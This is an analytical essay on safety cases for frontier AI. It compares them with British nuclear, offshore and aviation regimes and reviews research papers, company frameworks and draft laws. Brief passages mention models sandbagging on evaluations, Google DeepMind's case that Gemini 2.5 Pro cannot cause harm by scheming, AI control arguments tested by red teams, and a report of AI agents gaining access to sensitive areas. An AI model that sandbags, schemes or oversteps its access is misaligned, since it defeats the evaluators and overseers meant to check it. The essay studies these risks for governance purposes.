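Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the argument, while Buhl and colleagues concentrate on the decision it informs. Their safety case has four components: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence. They sketch a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths stays below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model does not cross any of several "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. The developer allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model, and has to write a new case once the improvements exceed that allowance. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be adequate.

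Under self-regulation, one team in the company would write the case, another would review and approve it, and senior management would decide. Buhl and colleagues want companies to commit to not deploying future generations of AI until the case has passed this internal review.

"Safety cases for frontier AI" describes two main uses for safety cases under government regulation. Developers might have to send them to a regulator that could learn from them but had no power to restrict deployment. Or a regulator could use them to judge whether developers had met a legal duty to manage risk, either before deployment or afterwards, for example when deciding whether a developer had been negligent.

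Buhl and colleagues then compare safety cases with specific rules. Rules are easier to enforce consistently, and outsiders can read them. Safety cases adapt better to new technology and put the work on the developers, who know the most about it. They conclude that conditions in frontier AI favour safety cases, because the technology changes quickly and only a handful of well-funded companies would have to bear the cost. This reasoning is about the AI industry, so it doesn't depend on what happened in nuclear power.

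They are less consistent about who should review the case. In their summary, they say an independent third party typically reviews it. In the main text, they say the reviewer may be inside the company, and they later describe third-party involvement as a goal to strive for, not a condition for using safety cases. A company can therefore follow most of their advice while reviewing its own case, with no outsider able to reject it.

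### The history in the two papers

Much of the history in both papers comes from one set of literature reviews. In early 2011, specialists wrote quick reviews of safety cases in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. The Health Foundation, a British charity, published the results in 2012, and *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) drew on them again. Buhl and colleagues cite both publications, along with a 2007 paper by Inge on the United Kingdom, to support their statement that many industries use safety cases. The statement names no country, but its three citations amount to two sources, both about Britain.

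For each of the main historical statements in the two papers, the table gives the industry and country, the meaning of "safety case", any success claimed, and the source cited.

| Statement | Industry and country | Meaning | Success claimed | Source, and whether the statement holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues: "used in six industries in the UK" | Six industries; UK | A way of presenting evidence | None | Sujan and colleagues. Mostly: the car industry had only recently taken an interest |
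| Clymer and colleagues: GSN is "standard in the UK for formatting safety cases" | No industry; UK | A document set out in a notation | None | SCSC's GSN standard. No: it defines the notation, not the format of British safety cases |
| Clymer and colleagues: "safety cases for some NASA spacecraft" were Bayesian networks | Space; US | An argument with probabilities | None | Morris and Beling. Doubtful |
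| Clymer and colleagues: guidelines "akin to the UK's Safety Assessment Principles" | Nuclear; UK | The legal regime | None | ONR's principles. Yes |
| Buhl and colleagues: "already common" in aviation and nuclear power | Two industries; no country | Unclear | None | Sujan and colleagues, the Health Foundation and Inge. Yes for British nuclear power, partly for aviation |
| Buhl and colleagues: a response to "accidents in the 1960s-80s" | Energy, petrochemicals, transport; no country | An alternative to detailed rules | People see it as more comprehensive and flexible | Leveson and Kelly. Partly: British nuclear licensing followed a fire in 1957 |
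| Buhl and colleagues: "a recognised best practice in the UK" | No industry; UK | Argument and document | Professional acceptance | Health Foundation. Yes, but acceptance is not a safety record |
| Buhl and colleagues: a regulator "must approve a safety case before granting a license" | Nuclear, petrochemicals, rail; no country | The legal regime | None | British, American and European rules and guidance. Not as worded |
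| Buhl and colleagues: the MoD requires them "for all equipment acquisitions" | Defence; UK | A document required by contract | None | Defence Standard 00-56. Largely, though the parties could agree to change its requirements |
| Buhl and colleagues: "a capable review body is essential" | Other industries; no country | A document that somebody checks | None without good review | Haddon-Cave, Leveson and others. Yes |

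None of these statements is a claim that safety cases have reduced accidents. Feakins and colleagues argue that both papers rely on other industries having used safety cases "successfully", but that word is Feakins and colleagues' own. Buhl and colleagues concede the lack of evidence and rely instead on the opinion of practitioners, most of whom think that safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted safety cases for their face validity, meaning that stating the reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit.

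The AI researchers also took some of the confusion from earlier writing on safety cases. Sujan and colleagues begin with the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, then apply the term to all six industries, including those where the law defined it differently or called the document a safety report. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management*, from 2013, describes safety cases as mandatory for most British safety-critical industries and as consisting of claims, arguments and evidence. Someone reading only that page would reasonably conclude that British law required CAE.

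Buhl and colleagues' short history gives safety cases a single origin, as the alternative to detailed rules. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, whom Buhl and colleagues cite on the lack of evidence, treat the practice as decades older than the theory of structured argument. Drawing on other sources for the history would have helped to separate safety case regimes from argument notations.

### GSN as a British standard

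Clymer and colleagues write that they summarise their example in GSN "following UK standards". The standard they cite comes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, whose members voluntarily agreed on how to draw the diagrams. The standard does not bind anyone who writes a safety case in another form.

GSN has been common in British military aviation, but neither the offshore nor the nuclear regulator requires it. Clymer and colleagues would have been closer to the example structure that ONR was giving its inspectors in 2024 if they had used CAE.

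An AI company could easily misread this and announce that it follows UK standards for safety cases because it drew its argument in GSN. It would sound as if the company had met British regulators' requirements, when it had only followed a convention for drawing diagrams.

### A licence to build or operate

Buhl and colleagues make their most specific claim about the law when they discuss how a government could judge whether AI developers comply with safety regulation. They list nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemical installations, and rail operators, and add that in these industries a regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. Each of their examples differs from this in some way:

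- **British nuclear power:** ONR can grant the site licence before the company has a safety case for building the reactor. The licence conditions then let ONR hold up construction and operation at later stages.
- **American nuclear power:** the rule they cite lists what an applicant must put in a "final safety analysis report". The order of events is right, but the document is a safety case only in a broad sense.
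- **Offshore installations:** acceptance of the safety case is itself what allows a platform to operate. The regulator does not then issue a separate safety licence.
- **Onshore chemical plants:** the operator submits a safety report, which under the original rules the regulator did not have to accept.
- **Railways:** they cite British regulations from 2000, which had ceased to apply in 2006.

It is still true that in British nuclear power and offshore oil, a regulator can stop hazardous work because of a bad safety case. But a government that wanted to copy the arrangement and took the sentence literally might set up a single approval at the start, whereas ONR's hold points spread its control over the life of the plant. AI models also change after release, so a sequence of consents may well suit them better than one licence.

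### Does aviation use safety cases?

Buhl and colleagues name aviation before any other industry in their abstract. Safety cases are much better established in other parts of aviation than they are for airliners, which most readers will think of first.

The statement fits air traffic management best. *Safety Case*, an article in an aviation encyclopedia, says that an international convention makes air traffic service providers responsible for the safety of the traffic they manage. The article infers that providers therefore bear the burden of proving that their service is acceptably safe and remains so. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual* teaches staff of the European air traffic organisation how to construct a case, and member states may also use it. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification* (2010) covers the production of safety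 cases. Its subtitle names aerodrome operators and air traffic service providers as its audience, but not aircraft manufacturers or airlines.

Military aircraft also have safety cases, as the Nimrod did. The military aviation authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, now includes a chapter on common pitfalls.

Sujan and colleagues point out that the airborne side of civil aviation, by contrast, does not require safety cases for certification, although it is known for rigorous practices and extremely low accident rates. They also note that regulators assess aircraft largely by checking compliance with standards, and assess systems on the ground differently. Both AI papers cite this article. Anyone who connects aviation's use of safety cases with how rarely airliners crash is therefore combining the practice of one part of the industry with the record of another.

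Buhl and colleagues could defend the claim that aviation has used safety cases widely if the documents required for aircraft software count as safety cases. In 1998, Bishop and Bloomfield listed the sectors that required explicit safety cases as the military, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power. They added that some other standards had equivalent requirements, including DO-178B, the avionics software standard of the time, which asked for an "accomplishment summary".

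But this is hard to reconcile with Buhl and colleagues' own definition. They insist that a safety case must argue for an outcome, that the system is safe enough. Arguing that the design adheres to safety standards or that the developer used the best available tests is not sufficient. A document that mainly reports compliance with a software standard would therefore not meet their definition. If they relaxed it to include such documents, they would also lose their contrast between safety cases and specific rules, because most companies that follow rules have to document their compliance.

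Airlines are a further exception. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, argues that the larger operators need a comprehensive safety case and can afford the specialists to write one. He acknowledges that, until recently, safety cases in aviation covered only parts of an operation. His need to make this argument in 2021 suggests that comprehensive safety cases were not yet common among airlines.

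Clymer and colleagues use aviation more carefully. Neither of their two aviation examples is a safety case. One is a risk matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets lower acceptable likelihoods for more severe accidents. The other is a "hard standard" that requires a navigation system to be able to locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles at a specified reliability. They use aviation to illustrate prescriptive rules, which make up much of civil aircraft certification.

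### Loose wording or a premise

Removing most of these mistakes would not change what either paper recommends. Buhl and colleagues argue that writing down the reasoning helps people find gaps in it, and this argument does not depend on what they say about aviation. Clymer and colleagues recommend GSN because it shows evaluators how the claims fit together, which is a good enough reason whether or not Britain has adopted the notation as a standard.

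The sentence about licences matters more, because it gives Buhl and colleagues' precedent for using safety cases to enforce the law. A corrected version would give fewer examples, mainly British nuclear power and offshore oil. Their recommendation would still hold, since they only ask governments to "consider" this use and make it depend on whether the regulator has enough expertise.

For self-regulation, they need a different kind of precedent, companies that write safety cases for their own purposes. They say that many do, including in aerospace, but their aerospace source is again Morris and Beling's paper on the Space Shuttle. Their other example, the self-driving car company Waymo, is better. Waymo has published its own approach to arguing that its cars are safe enough, which is much closer to what an AI company would do than what a nuclear operator does under its licence.

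The word "evaluator" causes a more serious problem in Clymer and colleagues' paper. They recommend that auditors keep checking the system after deployment and that evaluators revoke its certification if new evidence undermines the safety case. A regulator with legal powers can do this, but an industry committee can revoke only what the companies have agreed to let it revoke, and a company could leave the committee. Yet Clymer and colleagues address their recommendations to companies and regulators together, without saying which ones need a law. This is the closest either paper comes to using a merger as a premise, because the protection Clymer and colleagues want after deployment depends on somebody being able to withdraw permission.

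Buhl and colleagues handle this better. They define self-regulation and regulation separately, discuss the benefits of each in its own section, and list different institutional problems for each. They also draw the right lesson from the Nimrod, that a safety case may do little good without a capable reviewer. They apparently don't think a structured argument is enough by itself, since they warn decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until reviewers have built up their skills.

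Feakins and colleagues object to two of Clymer and colleagues' other recommendations on historical grounds. The first is that evaluators should read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. They are right about the history, but Clymer and colleagues have borrowed little more than the name. Their risk case is an opposing argument, in which outside experts set out how the AI could cause a catastrophe, and the evaluator hears both sides as if the AI were on trial. Nobody argued the opposing side for the Nimrod, and doing so for AI would provide some of the challenge that Wilkinson valued in a regulator.

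The second objection is to Clymer and colleagues' proposal to turn guidelines for safety cases into hard standards where possible. Feakins and colleagues consider this contrary to the goal-setting regulation on which safety cases rest. But the offshore regime has always combined goals with fixed requirements, as Cullen recommended. The critics overstate how much the regime relies on goals alone, and Clymer and colleagues' mixture of the two is closer to British practice.

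Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about timing. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the decision to deploy, and mention only briefly that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering choices made throughout their development, not just because they passed the final tests. Buhl and colleagues come closer to meeting this objection, because they want developers to sketch the case when they plan a training run, use it to choose safeguards, and update it after release.

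Both papers also leave out most of ALARP. In their examples, the developer can stop once it has shown that the risk is below a number, which a British duty holder could not do. Buhl and colleagues mention that other industries have a range of risk in which ALARP applies, but they do not include it in their sketch. An AI developer with an estimated risk of 0.09% and a cheap way to halve it would meet Clymer and colleagues' example threshold without halving it.

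Sujan and colleagues had considered a similar question about healthcare, which also had little experience of safety cases. They suggested that hospitals might best use safety cases to set out and think through their risks, rather than to show regulators that the risks were acceptable, because safety management was less mature in healthcare than in the older industries and neither the regulators nor the people they regulated had enough expertise. This advice is close to Buhl and colleagues' first option for governments, in which developers share their safety cases with a regulator that cannot yet block deployment.

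## AI safety cases in institutes, companies and law since 2024

The AI Security Institute (AISI) already has some of the expertise that such a regulator would need. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to test and study advanced AI models, and renamed it in February 2025. But AISI "is not a regulator", as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). AI companies cooperate with it voluntarily, and can release a model even if AISI considers it unsafe.

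### AISI's sketches

*Safety cases at AISI* (2024) took its definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, as Buhl and colleagues had. It referred only briefly to "existing industries which use safety cases" and did not claim that safety cases had made those industries safer.

AISI did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. It planned instead to write sketches, each outlining a possible argument for one safety method. A sketch for AI control, for example, might rely on a red team failing to break the developer's restrictions. The author would have to say where the developer will use the model, what the restrictions are, and whether the red team can keep trying until something works. The author would also have to argue that the red team was capable and had a good reason to succeed, because otherwise its failure would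 be weak evidence that the restrictions work.

AISI mentioned GSN and CAE as standard methods but was unsure how much structure an AI safety case needed. It expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the format.

The institute's researchers then considered how companies might use the finished case. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, argued that safety cases could support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises announced at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A blog post about the paper, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, describes a procedure in which a writer sends the case to a red team. The red team either returns it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it.

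This procedure lets someone reject a safety case, which GSN and CAE do not. But the blog post says that safety cases are probably most useful now for decisions inside companies, so the person who can reject the case may be a manager who wants to release the model. A company could send the case to an outside red team, but the company would choose the team and could presumably overrule it.

The post calls safety cases "a widely used technique" and cites the reviews by Sujan and colleagues and by Inge, which Buhl and colleagues had also used. "Technique" is a fair word for the argument, but it doesn't convey that some of the companies in those reviews used the technique because the law required them to.

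### A cyber argument, claim by claim

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out one argument in detail. They came from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and they used CAE because it is simpler to read than GSN. The template is an inability argument: the model cannot do serious harm through cyberattacks, even without safeguards. Its main claims, from the top down, are these:

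1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
2. This is true of both conventional attacks and novel ones.
3. For conventional attacks, it is true of each important risk model, meaning a combination of attacker, method and target. In the worked example, the model does not enable a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
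4. The model stays below the apprentice's level on two sets of test tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
5. The evaluators carried out the tests properly and drew out the model's full ability.

Developers should first check whether the model can help with the easiest ways to cause harm. If it cannot, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that apprentices solve 40 of 100 tasks in the first set and the model solves 25. The fourth claim then holds for that set. But if the evaluators give the model better tools and train it on good solutions, it might solve 45, and the claim would fail. The fifth claim therefore has to rule out both that the evaluators did not try hard enough and that the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call **sandbagging**.

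CAE works well here. Goemans and colleagues attach side-claims to the steps of the argument, for example that the tasks are representative of real attacks. The gas detection argument lacked this kind of reason for trusting its tests. Goemans and colleagues also record **defeaters**, which are ways a claim could fail despite its evidence. For example, because the company wants to release the model, evaluators may choose tasks that it does badly.

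The branch on novel attacks is weaker. Three items of evidence support it: the developer monitors for new types of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and has an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues faulted this branch for its missing argument, but the content of the evidence is a bigger problem. It shows that the developer would probably notice a novel attack and respond to it, but doesn't show that the model could not enable one.

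Goemans and colleagues acknowledge two defeaters for this branch: the harm could happen faster than the response, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market. They leave both for a full safety case to answer. Better wording could not remove the second, because it concerns what the company will do when its safety case fails. In the offshore industry, the regulator, HSE, can order the platform to stop.

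The template also depends on somebody outside it to decide how much risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues assume that this person or body has already weighed the model's benefits, and they set no numerical limit because nobody could reliably test whether a model met one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in a cyber inability argument. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped them improve the case.

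Goemans and colleagues list nuclear energy, offshore development, aviation, railways, software and autonomous vehicles as precedents. They later write that safety cases "typically use a structured notation". This may be true of the research literature, but it is misleading about nuclear energy and offshore development, where British regulators require no notation. The mistake does not affect their template, which needs only a clear layout.

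The argument itself has become outdated faster. In November 2024, the researchers could write that no language model had led to novel cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The developer of such a model probably could not complete the template honestly, and would have to argue instead that the model's safeguards work.

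AISI called the template a proof of concept and said that a full safety case would also cover matters such as safety culture and staff training. That would bring it closer to an offshore safety case, which also covers the company's management system.

### Safety engineers respond

Researchers at York, where GSN originated, wanted AI safety cases to cover more than the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses GSN to combine four arguments, on ethics, on the whole system in which people use the AI, on models trained for one purpose, and on general-purpose models. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. One example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors know that a drug that raises blood pressure is dangerous for a patient whose pressure is already high, and engineers can penalise the model during training for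 recommending the drug to such a patient. The safety case should connect the clinical claim about the danger to the technical claim about training.

Habli and colleagues seriously challenge AISI's template by pointing out that a model does not cause harm by itself. A biological threat, for example, also requires a person with bad intentions and the necessary materials. A safety case that covers only a model's abilities can therefore miss dangers and safeguards outside the model.

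Their history is better than the AI researchers' in one respect, because they explain that safety cases were part of a shift to goal-based regulation. They follow this shift from nuclear power to offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017. They also report criticism of the lack of evidence for safety cases.

Yet Habli and colleagues also merge safety case regimes with safety argument notations. They write that safety cases consist of a structured argument and have been an accepted method "for six decades", but in 2021 Habli and two co-authors dated the theory of structured argument to the 1990s. Habli and colleagues hope that regulators who approve safety cases will read their paper, but the BIG argument works the same way with or without a regulator.

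Feakins and colleagues made the most direct criticism of how AI researchers had adopted safety cases. Their criticism matters because the ideas have spread to the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda, which both define safety cases by citing Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues also criticise Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about organisational culture are relevant only to less capable models, and argue that the more capable a model is, the more it probably needs a safe organisation around it.

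As an alternative, the paper presents its own GSN argument that a frontier AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. The argument covers two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, and for each it considers development, deployment and what happens afterwards. This is an improvement on testing a finished model. But most of the paper's criticism concerns engineering technique, and it leaves regulation for future research. Where it mentions the law, it says that energy companies must produce safety cases under the 1992 offshore regulations, but the 2005 Regulations replaced those in 2006.

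Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop CAE, co-wrote *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, but may no longer be, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write a coherent document that no human has thought through. It proposes that the decision-maker should write a statement of their own understanding and show that they can explain the case, make predictions from it, and challenge and revise it. QinetiQ's staff, who signed off the Nimrod work without reading the reports, would almost certainly have failed such a test. The researchers have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

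One York paper uses the example of an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. RobotCorp has to judge how far it can trust the agent, but AI developers do not currently give their customers safety cases for their models. Another York paper, Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *What's Your Context* (2025), reports a similar problem for engineers who want to use general-purpose AI in medicine or self-driving cars. A safety case that a developer writes only for its own managers does little to help these engineers or companies like RobotCorp.

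### What the companies have adopted

By 2025, more than 11 AI companies had published safety frameworks, which set out the main risks, how the company will measure them and what it will do about them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) argued that these frameworks already relied implicitly on safety cases, because a company that releases a model after tests find no dangerous capabilities is making an inability argument. It proposed that companies promise not to deploy a model, or train a larger one, until a safety case had shown that it was safe to do so. This would work like one of ONR's hold points, except that the company itself would decide whether it could proceed.

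Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, called for a "safety case with red team validation" at one of its levels of protection. Under the 2025 version, an internal governance body decided whether the safety case was adequate. Anthropic's 2024 policy mentioned "affirmative cases" for more dangerous future models, and gave the final decision to its chief executive and another senior manager. Neither company's framework gave an outsider the power to reject a case.

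Google DeepMind has also published a safety case. It argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by **scheming**, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
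- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Six outside reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett, spent about a day a week on the case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praised the case's clarity but challenged its first premise. Google DeepMind had claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but supported this with little more than an analogy. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

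Only the first example meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion for financial losses. Both examples were also accidents, and sabotage by a model would still have to get past the people checking its changes. But the CrowdStrike update got past similar checks even though nobody was trying to hide the fault, so the reviewers' doubt about the premise seems justified.

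They also found many breaches of CAE's rules, including undefined terms and missing reasons for steps in the argument. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", or said whether "internal deployment" covered a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A notation can help a reader find faults like these.

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. That doubt could not arise with an offshore platform, because the regulator's decision depends on the case. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and could comment on a draft afterwards. It did not have to change its case or its plans.

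Anthropic publishes risk reports, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed. METR worked more closely with the developer than Barrett's team did, but Anthropic would still make the decision even if a review were critical.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. As in Buhl and colleagues' paper, the comparison with aviation does not fit airliners.

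Under OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). These reviewers include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a training run would be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. The head of research might therefore have to review a case for which he or she is responsible, although the other reviewers could still veto the run.

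Under one of the guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This resembles an operating rule at a nuclear power station. It is a useful addition, because most AI proposals have borrowed the safety argument from older industries but left out the limits on daily operation. On the day of the Chinese report, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest model after reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. The pause was voluntary, so the company could also choose to resume.

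### Reports to governments

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law lets companies design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe this as "trust but verify", because public bodies can check what the companies say. Companies do not need the state's approval before they release a model.

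Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, 2026). Under the EU AI Act, those measures can include withdrawing a model from the market.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, explaining why the risks are acceptable. This report comes close to a safety case, but the developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to accept the report. In this respect the Code resembles the original rules for British chemical plants.

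Martino Lena points out that developers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, so that developers would have to disclose them but could still choose as they liked. That would make different companies' reports easier to compare. An offshore operator also sets some of its own criteria, but it must persuade HSE that they are good enough before the platform can operate.

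### Who has to prove what

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model and prove its case there. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

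Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The evaluators would register with the department but could certify their own competence. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

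The draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas British offshore law puts it on the company. If a developer's tests left it unclear whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, an offshore-style regulator could refuse permission because the developer had not shown that the model was safe. Under the draft bill, the same results would help the developer, because the government would have to show a court that disaster was imminent. The developer might be better off running fewer tests, since that would give the government less evidence.

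Piper Alpha shows how strict a standard "imminent" is. Before the fire, a good inspector might have discovered that people were not following the permit system properly. That would have been an excellent reason to withhold acceptance of a safety case, but it probably would not have convinced a judge that the platform was about to explode.

One reason to involve a court is that officials can be wrong or act for political reasons. Another is that a regulator with too few experts might delay useful models or approve dangerous ones without reading their safety cases. But a law can provide for appeals without making the government prove its case first, as the 2005 offshore Regulations did.

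Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought Anthropic's draft was much weaker and would arguably make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the section that would override some state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything the company would ultimately like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

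Another American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), adopts parts of nuclear regulation but not the safety case. Government agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check those safeguards. The proposal would give AI companies a stronger overseer than any AISI sketch does. But its regulation is mainly prescriptive, so companies would mostly have to show that they had followed the rules, with less need to argue that their models were safe.

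The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of evidence of safety before release and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. AISI's work on safety cases could help provide that evidence, but only Parliament can create the power. The committee also suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

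### The parts that each one has

The table compares these documents, laws and proposals with British offshore law.

| Item | Argument and notation | Who judges it | Can an outsider reject it? | What follows from rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore law | Reasoned case; no set notation | HSE and the Secretary of State | Yes, before operation | The platform may not operate |
| Cyber template by Goemans and colleagues | Argument in CAE | Left to the user | No | Nothing |
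| Procedure of Hilton and colleagues | Argument; notation undecided | A red team, then a decision-maker | Only if the company chooses one | The case goes back to its writer |
| BIG argument by Habli and colleagues | Argument in GSN | Left to the user | No | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind's scheming case | Structured argument | The company | No, though outsiders have reviewed it | The company decides |
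| Anthropic's risk reports | Risk report | The company | No, though METR has reviewed them | The company decides |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Structured documents; safety case as the aim | Several senior managers | No | A manager's veto stops the training run |
| California's law | The company's own safety framework | State bodies can check claims | Not before release | No approval to withhold |
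| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Written justification; no set notation | The AI Office | Not before release | The AI Office can later require changes or withdrawal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation | The Commerce Department, then a court | Yes, if the government proves imminent danger | The court blocks the model |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Set safeguards for each hazard level | Independent examiners | Examiners check the safeguards | Penalties for hiding known risks |

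## Which safety record belongs to which practice

Most arrangements for AI include a written argument or something close to one, but almost none lets an outsider stop a release because the argument is poor. How much this matters depends on what made the older industries safer. An AI company can get much of the benefit on its own if writing the arguments made them safer, but not if the regulator did.

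### The missing premise

Someone who has read about Piper Alpha and then about AI safety cases might reason like this:

1. Industries with safety case regimes became safer.
2. Those regimes use safety cases.
3. A safety case is a structured argument.
4. Therefore, structured arguments will make AI safer.

The two 2024 papers on AI supply versions of steps 2 and 3. Neither claims step 1, but a reader can easily add it.

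In step 2, "safety case" means a document that a company must submit and a regulator can refuse, but in step 3 it means a piece of reasoning, which anybody can write. Even if the meaning stayed the same, the conclusion would not follow, because an industry can use something that contributes little to its safety, such as the operator's address that offshore safety cases must include.

A fall in accidents under a safety case regime is evidence that structured arguments would help without a regulator only if the arguments produced a measurable share of the fall and would have done so without one. Suppose an industry introduces a safety case law, hires inspectors, and sees its fatal accidents fall from 20 a year to 10. Writing the arguments might have prevented eight of the ten accidents avoided each year, because engineers noticed hazards they had missed. It might have prevented none, if the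 inspectors' visits accounted for the whole fall. Or it might have prevented eight, but only because the engineers knew an inspector would read what they wrote. The accident figures would be the same in all three cases, but a company that writes safety cases only for itself could expect a similar benefit only in the first, where the writing helped without the inspectors.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins similarly suggest that a good study might find, for example, that some benefit of safety cases appears only when the writers expect a regulator to review their work rigorously.

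### What the North Sea record can show

Zotov, who wants airlines to adopt safety cases, writes that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and have ceased since the regime began. But such accidents are rare, so a quiet period can be luck. Suppose they had happened once every 15 years on average, which is an invented rate. If they occurred at random and the regime changed nothing, the chance of having none in the 28 years between the 1992 Regulations coming into force and Zotov's paper would be

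e^(−28/15) ≈ 0.15.

A 15% chance is too high to dismiss. Even if the rate really did fall, the comparison cannot show why, because the safety case was introduced at the same time as pipeline valves, more inspectors and protection for safety representatives.

Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, William Reilly, who co-chaired the US presidential commission on the disaster, said that the fatality rate in the Gulf of Mexico was five times that in the North Sea. Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US* quotes him as saying that the North Sea is also the harsher environment. The commission later recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case, as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins recounts in *Explaining "Safety Case"*.

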